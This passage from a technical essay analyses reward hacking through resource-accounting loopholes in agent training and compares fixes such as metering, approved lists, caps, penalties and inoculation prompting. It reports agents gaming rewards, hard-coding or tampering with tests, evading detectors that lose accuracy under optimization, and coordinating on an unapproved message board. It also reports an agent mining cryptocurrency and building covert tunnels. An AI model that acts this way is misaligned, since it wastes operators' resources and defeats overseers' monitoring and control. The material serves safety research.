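The calculation above assumes that each channel's use stays constant, but a strongly optimized policy shifts to the channels that remain open after each patch. A leak that is small because few rollouts use it may then become large, unless a cap on the resource limits it.

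In the Hugging Face incident, agents used one another's work, a resource that an ordinary ledger would not record. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A charge on an agent's own tokens would not have covered the help it received. The developer's total bill would have included all the tokens, but it would not have shown that agents were pooling them for a purpose nobody had approved.

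This channel was large, and OpenAI had seen signs of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. Another team had seen an agent use the board about a month earlier. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Axios also reports that OpenAI's models had sometimes received positive rewards after using unintended methods in one earlier training run. A serious channel can therefore survive even when it is fairly easy to detect, because nobody acts on the evidence.

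### Measuring with the detector that guides the patches

If a detector raises no false alarms, the rate of loophole use that it measures is

measured rate = true rate × share of loophole use that the detector catches

Xiaomi's grader confirmed a rate of at most 2% for MiMo. If the measured rate was 2%, the true rate would be about 2% if the grader caught nearly everything, and 20% if it caught a tenth. The measured rate alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

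In a patch loop, the detector is likely to catch a smaller share of loophole use over time. Patches based on its findings remove the channels it recognises best, while penalties based on them encourage the ways of using a channel that it is least able to recognise. The measured rate of loophole use then falls whether or not the true rate does. In the table above, the measured rate dropped from 89% to 10% while almost every attempt still used the loophole. *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking in code, describes using a monitor in training as a feedback loop, because optimization changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. Testing the detector before training doesn't solve this, since Wong and colleagues found that accuracy measured beforehand was a poor guide to how well a detector would work during training.

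They could tell when a detector was failing because they knew the loophole in advance and, like the Tencent team, had a separate way to identify its use. For resource use, a cloud bill or a power reading could provide that separate check if the developer kept it out of both the reward and the search for loopholes. Once the developer starts using the bill to find and patch loopholes, more and more of the remaining channels will be ones that don't show up on it.

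A second detector helps if it misses different loopholes. Suppose one detector finds 40 loopholes, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second detector found half of the loopholes on the first list, so if the two detectors' misses are independent, its 30 are probably about half of all loopholes, which makes the total about 60. The two lists contain 50 different loopholes, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. But the lists would be the same if there were another 140 loopholes that neither detector could recognise.

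Different language models can miss the same exploits. When Huang and colleagues showed the 56 exploits that had passed their first review panel to a panel of different language models, the second panel passed 44 of them. The true share of exploits that escape review could also be higher than the 6.5% they measured, because they count an exploit only if another panel of language models confirms it. Exploits that both the confirming panel and the reviewers miss are left out of the calculation.

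People can get a more direct estimate by examining a random sample of rollouts, whether or not the detector flagged them. If they check 300 and find no loophole use, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But the estimate covers only loophole use that they would recognise from their records. For example, a transcript of ROME's work on a programming task might not have shown processor usage.

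## Fixes that close a whole class of channels, and what they cost

A patch can cover much more than the loophole that prompted it. Suppose an agent saves tokens by leaving a brute-force search running in the background. The developer could ban that one command, ban all background processes, charge for processor time, or limit the agent to two processors. Banning the command leaves similar commands available, while the processor limit applies to any program the agent writes.

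*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls ad hoc patches insufficient. It attributes reward hacking partly to compression, where a reward reduces everything the developer cares about to one number and so gives very different behaviours the same score. For example, a token ledger scores a command the same however many processors it uses.

According to Yudkowsky, a blocked strategy returns in a similar form when the search reuses the same criterion, the domain has too many options to list, and no specification settles every case. Each broader fix removes or weakens one of these conditions.

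### Metering at the point of supply

A developer can count whatever resource use the machine, network or cloud account records against the agent's budget, regardless of how the agent gained access. This supplies the missing specification for the resources it covers.

Linux can already do much of this. It sorts processes into control groups and records what each group uses, so each rollout can have its own group. *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes a controller for coding agents that aligns these groups with individual tool calls, which would let a ledger charge for each call. In a preliminary test with several agents competing for memory, the controller cut the longest delays for high-priority work by 29%. The test was about sharing a machine fairly, so it shows that metering at this level is practical but not how a policy would respond to the charges.

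Dividing a total fairly is harder than measuring it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, the kernel charges memory to the group that first used it, and the charge stays there until the memory is freed, even if the process moves to another group. When several groups use the same memory, it is unpredictable which one the kernel will charge. Delayed writes to disk have a similar problem. The kernel assigns each file's writes to one group, so when several groups write to a file at once, it is likely to attribute many of the writes to the wrong group. On some file systems, it attributes all delayed writes to the top-level group, which belongs to no single rollout.

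Suppose 16 rollouts on one machine all read the same 8-gigabyte dataset. Linux keeps one copy in memory and charges it to a single rollout, so the machine's total is correct, but that rollout's usage is overstated and the other 15 are understated. This only adds noise to the rewards if chance determines which rollout is charged, but if the policy can influence that, training will reinforce leaving the charge to other rollouts, which doesn't reduce total memory use.

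Elapsed time has a different flaw, because a rollout can be slow through no fault of its own. Standard Linux counters show how long a group waited for a processor but not which group it waited for. Li, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SchedBlame*, present a tool that fills this gap. It splits a group's demand for processor time into four parts:

demand = time running + time waiting behind its own processes + time waiting behind others + time stopped by its own quota

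A ledger could charge a rollout for the time it ran but not for the time it spent waiting behind others. It could also charge a rollout for delaying others, since the tool records how much processor time each group used while another was waiting. On a 96-core machine with 84 containers (isolated environments for programs), running the tool reduced a database's throughput by about 1% and used 6% of one core. The tool doesn't capture delays that a program causes without occupying the processor another program needs, for example by filling a memory cache they share.

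Giving every rollout its own virtual machine would avoid most of these disputes, because the machine's total usage would belong to one rollout. But it would also leave capacity idle. The sandbox system behind ROME, described in *Let It Flow*, supports tens of thousands of environments at once and shifts resources between them as demand changes. Dedicated machines would lose much of that flexibility.

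Once the accounting charges an agent for every resource it uses inside the meters' boundary, the only uncharged channels are outside that boundary, so those are the only loopholes training can reinforce. A developer who installs a thorough meter therefore has more reason to control what crosses the boundary.

### Allowing only listed resources

Yudkowsky's remedy was to have an AI choose from a list of approved strategies, rather than from every conceivable strategy except those on a growing list of bans. For resources, this means an agent can use a website, tool or credential only if the developer has listed it, so a channel that nobody has thought of is closed by default. The domain is no longer too rich to list, because the developer has restricted it to what is on the list.

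Xiaomi's network-isolated training containers come close to this. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that they still include the third-party packages that a project needs for rebuilding offline.

Xiaomi applied the same idea to the reward in its cybersecurity tasks, where an agent must write an input that triggers a particular bug. A large program can crash in dozens of ways, so the developers accept a crash only if its type and location match the original bug report. This spares them from adding a rule against each kind of wrong crash. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, though it would presumably reject an input that triggers the right bug but makes the program crash in a different function.

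The main drawback of approved lists is that they wrongly reject resources that honest work needs, and this becomes more likely as tasks get longer. Suppose a list covers 98% of those resources, and each one a task needs has an independent 2% chance of being missing. The chance that the list covers everything is 67% for a task that needs 20 resources and 13% for one that needs 100. To give the 20-resource task a 95% chance, the list would have to cover 99.7%.

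These failures create pressure to widen the list, since every blocked task is a reason to add an entry and people rarely have a reason to delete entries they no longer need. Additions also become harder to review, because each new tool can combine with all the earlier ones.

A single entry on an approved list can permit much more than it seems to. An entry for a command line or a programming language, for example, allows any computation the machine can perform. Network permissions have a similar weakness. In the disputed ROME incident, the agent tried to establish covert network tunnels as well as mine cryptocurrency, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. A tunnel carries one kind of traffic inside another, so it may pass through a connection that the rules allow. An approved list protects best when each entry permits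 one narrow action, but a list that narrow also blocks legitimate work most often.

### Teaching the purpose behind the patches

After patching 20 channels, a developer has 20 examples of what the patches were meant to prevent. Armstrong hoped an agent would learn the general rule from such examples. An agent that did would no longer search for strategies using the criterion that made the blocked ones attractive.

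But the developer noticed every patched channel, so all 20 examples fit both "don't waste resources" and "don't waste resources in ways the developer notices". A learner that favours simple rules would do well with the vases, since "break no vases" is simpler than a list of colours, but it has less reason to favour the intended rule here. Armstrong saw a related danger, that the AI would learn to manipulate the person supplying the patches.

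Xiaomi trained its model on corrected examples before reinforcement learning. For cases where the model had looked up a published fix, Xiaomi had it reflect on its faulty reasoning and rewrote the turn where it went wrong. The rewritten reasoning kept the original mistake recognisable so that the correction was explicit, and the rest of the example followed the task description. Xiaomi reports that the examples improved the model's alignment but gives no figure for their effect, and it still expected the model to find new shortcuts as training changed it.

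Examples of bad behaviour can affect how models treat exploits they haven't seen. EleutherAI trained two models on exploits and tested them on 13 new types. Both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look, but without being asked, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. Corrected examples might generalise just as unevenly.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the most useful comparison of fixes. They used an arithmetic game much like the one Ward and colleagues used, in which the model can cheat by changing either the problem or the test. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 96% of attempts. When they removed the cheating examples before training, cheating stayed near zero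 and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any fix they tried.

Telling the model not to tamper with the test reduced hacking quickly but hurt its honest performance. The share of problems it solved honestly fell to zero under the stricter of two instructions and settled near 40% under the milder one. Reducing the reward for detected tampering worked better. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought hacking below 20% while honest performance kept improving.

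The penalty also reduced hard-coding of answers, which it didn't target. On another set of programming problems, the unpenalised model hard-coded answers in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, and the penalty cut this to as little as 15%. On a harder set, the rate fell from 14% to 3%. This is some evidence for Armstrong's hope. But before any of this training, the model hard-coded only 3% of its passing solutions on the first set, so even the 15% rate was five times the original. The penalty may have taught the model a general rule, or it may only have limited how much of a cheating habit it acquired.

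### Permitting the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer permits or requests the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt instead of banning it, then removes that instruction before deployment. If the prompt already asks for hacks, training can make them more common when the prompt allows them without changing what the model does by default.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this on two models. Their training prompt explained that the game had a loophole and described how to override the test. Both models hacked in nearly 100% of attempts with this prompt, and almost never after it was removed. Honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

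The prompt named the loophole that the researchers then tested, so the result shows that an instruction can stop a known exploit from becoming a habit. It doesn't show that the model would avoid exploiting an unknown channel. A developer who can describe a loophole that precisely can usually patch it too.

A broader instruction could be more useful. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used training prompts that instructed a model to care only about passing the provided tests. When every training solution was hard-coded, the model performed better after training than before it with two of the four prompts, and when half of the solutions were correct, it did so with all four. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well, so the prompt can be general but has to be relevant. Anthropic adds that it is hard to predict which prompts will work, and that longer training sometimes weakened the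 effect.

Inoculation also leaves the model capable of the behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) measured how often a 27-billion-parameter model wrote programs that hard-coded the expected answers. After ordinary training on hacked examples, the model did so in 96.3% of attempts. A version of inoculation that mixed in clean examples reduced this to 4.9%, but the rate rose to 75.6% when a user typed the training instruction or something close to it.

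They replaced the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type and deleted the token after training. The rate under the typed instruction fell to 29.7%, about the same as the original model's 31.5%, but they conclude that the method hides the behaviour rather than erasing it. They also cite earlier findings that inoculation gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning, and that a sentence similar in form to the training prompt can bring the behaviour back even if it means the opposite. An agent inoculated with "only the recorded cost matters" might start using uncharged channels again when a user innocently asks it to keep recorded costs down.

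The wording has to be in the prompt, at least on current evidence. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a model could instead be trained on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This training did not protect the model against the wider misalignment that can follow from learning to hack.

None of these experiments involved a resource ledger, where permitting the exploit would also waste resources. A fake test result takes almost no compute to produce, so a developer can tolerate thousands of them during training, but an agent permitted to use uncharged processors would actually use them. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, 43.8% of it on rollouts, so permitting waste in every rollout could be expensive even if the habit disappeared by the end of training.

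### Weakening the incentive

A developer can also leave channels open but reduce the reward for using them, or limit how far training can push the policy toward them. Both approaches leave the policy's search criterion unchanged, and both work on channels that nobody has discovered.

The simplest version is a lower price. By the earlier calculation, an agent gains from moving work off the ledger only if the charge it avoids exceeds the channel's drawbacks. With an ordinary price per token, that charge grows without limit as tasks get larger. Xiaomi's length penalty has a maximum. A successful attempt of length ℓ loses

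X × [clip((ℓ/ℓ* − 1 − δ)/(s − δ), 0, 1)]^γ

where clip keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. The reference length ℓ* is a chosen percentile of the successful attempts at the same task. The penalty begins when an attempt exceeds this length by a fraction δ and reaches its maximum, X, at a fraction s. The exponent γ sets how gradually it rises. Failed attempts pay nothing, and neither does any attempt at a task with a low pass rate, which leaves room to explore hard problems.

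With a reference length of 10,000 tokens and illustrative values of X = 0.1, δ = 0.2, s = 1 and γ = 1, an attempt of 12,000 tokens gets no penalty, one of 16,000 gets a penalty of 0.05, and any above 20,000 gets 0.1. Of the three uncharged channels in the earlier example, E and F reduced the average reward by 0.12 and 0.25, more than the maximum penalty, so they would never be worth using, whatever the size of the task. D reduced it by 0.05, so it would be worth using only for attempts longer than 16,000 tokens.

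This protection weakens if the agent hides tokens in D in enough of its successful attempts, because the reference length then falls and attempts of ordinary length that hide nothing are penalised. The rule therefore works best while uncharged use is rare. Xiaomi reports that its penalty slowed the growth in tokens and helped the model generalise, but did not test whether it affected hidden resource use.

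### Caps in place of prices

A cap ends or restricts a run once its usage reaches a limit, with no charge below that limit. An agent that can finish within the cap gains nothing by moving work elsewhere, but one that can't may lose the whole reward. The table uses channel D again to compare a charge of 0.002 per unit with a cap of 200 units, assuming that a run that reaches the cap earns 0.

| Units the task needs | Gain from D under the price | Gain from D under the cap |
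|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 200 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 250 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The cap removes the incentive on the three smaller tasks but roughly doubles it on the largest. A developer should therefore set the cap well above what honest work needs and score a capped run as a failure, so that an agent can't avoid a bad result by hitting the cap.

A high cap limits the worst case but gives the agent no reason to economise. Attempts can then grow longer, as they did when Xiaomi trained on coding tasks without its grading agent. More of them hit the length limit, and improvements in the pass rate became hard to sustain. With the grader, token length grew only gradually.

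Limits set where a resource is supplied apply to every program in a rollout, including those the ledger omits. Linux can refuse to start new processes above a set number and can kill a group's processes when they reach the group's memory limit. Memory use may briefly exceed that limit, according to the Linux kernel documentation. A softer limit slows the group down instead, which gives a monitoring program time to intervene. The kernel also counts how often a group reaches its limits, so a developer could see from a rising count that the policy has begun to use more of a resource that the ledger doesn't yet charge for.

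### Limiting what training changes

A drift penalty on the whole response limits legitimate learning as well as hacking, and in the Tencent experiment it only delayed the hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* instead penalises changes in the probabilities a language model assigns to the words of the prompt, leaving the probabilities of its answer free to change. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy was equal or better, and the reward and environment stayed the same.

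This is promising because the developer doesn't need to know what the loophole is. According to the paper, the effect occurs because changes in how a model represents the task help it learn to hack. That may not carry over to resource use, since an agent that moves a calculation to an uncharged processor is still doing the task it was asked to do, and so may not need to read the prompt differently.

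Developers can combine these fixes, and the gaps in one often fall where another is strong.

| Fix | Coverage | Cost to honest work | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for one channel | That channel and perhaps close variants | Usually small, but a badly aimed patch can block honest solutions | Every other channel |
| Meter at the point of supply | All use of the metered resource inside the boundary | Slight overhead, or idle capacity with dedicated machines | Shared use and anything outside the boundary |
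| Approved list | Everything unlisted, including unknown channels | High on long or unusual tasks | Broad entries and combinations of entries |
| Penalties and corrected examples | Known loopholes, with partial carry-over to others | Low for penalties in Countdown-Code, unmeasured for Xiaomi's examples | Channels unlike the examples |
| Inoculation prompt | Default behaviour after training, for whatever the prompt permits | Slower honest learning and real waste during training | Prompts that resemble the training instruction |
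| Lower or bounded price | Any channel whose drawbacks outweigh the charge it avoids | None directly, but less reason to economise | Channels with almost no drawbacks |
| Cap | Any use of the capped resource, by any route | Failure on tasks that need more than the cap | Waste below the cap and a strong incentive to evade it on large tasks |
| Penalty on changed prompt probabilities | Hacks on three tested tasks, without identifying the loophole | No loss of accuracy on those tasks | Unknown for resource use |
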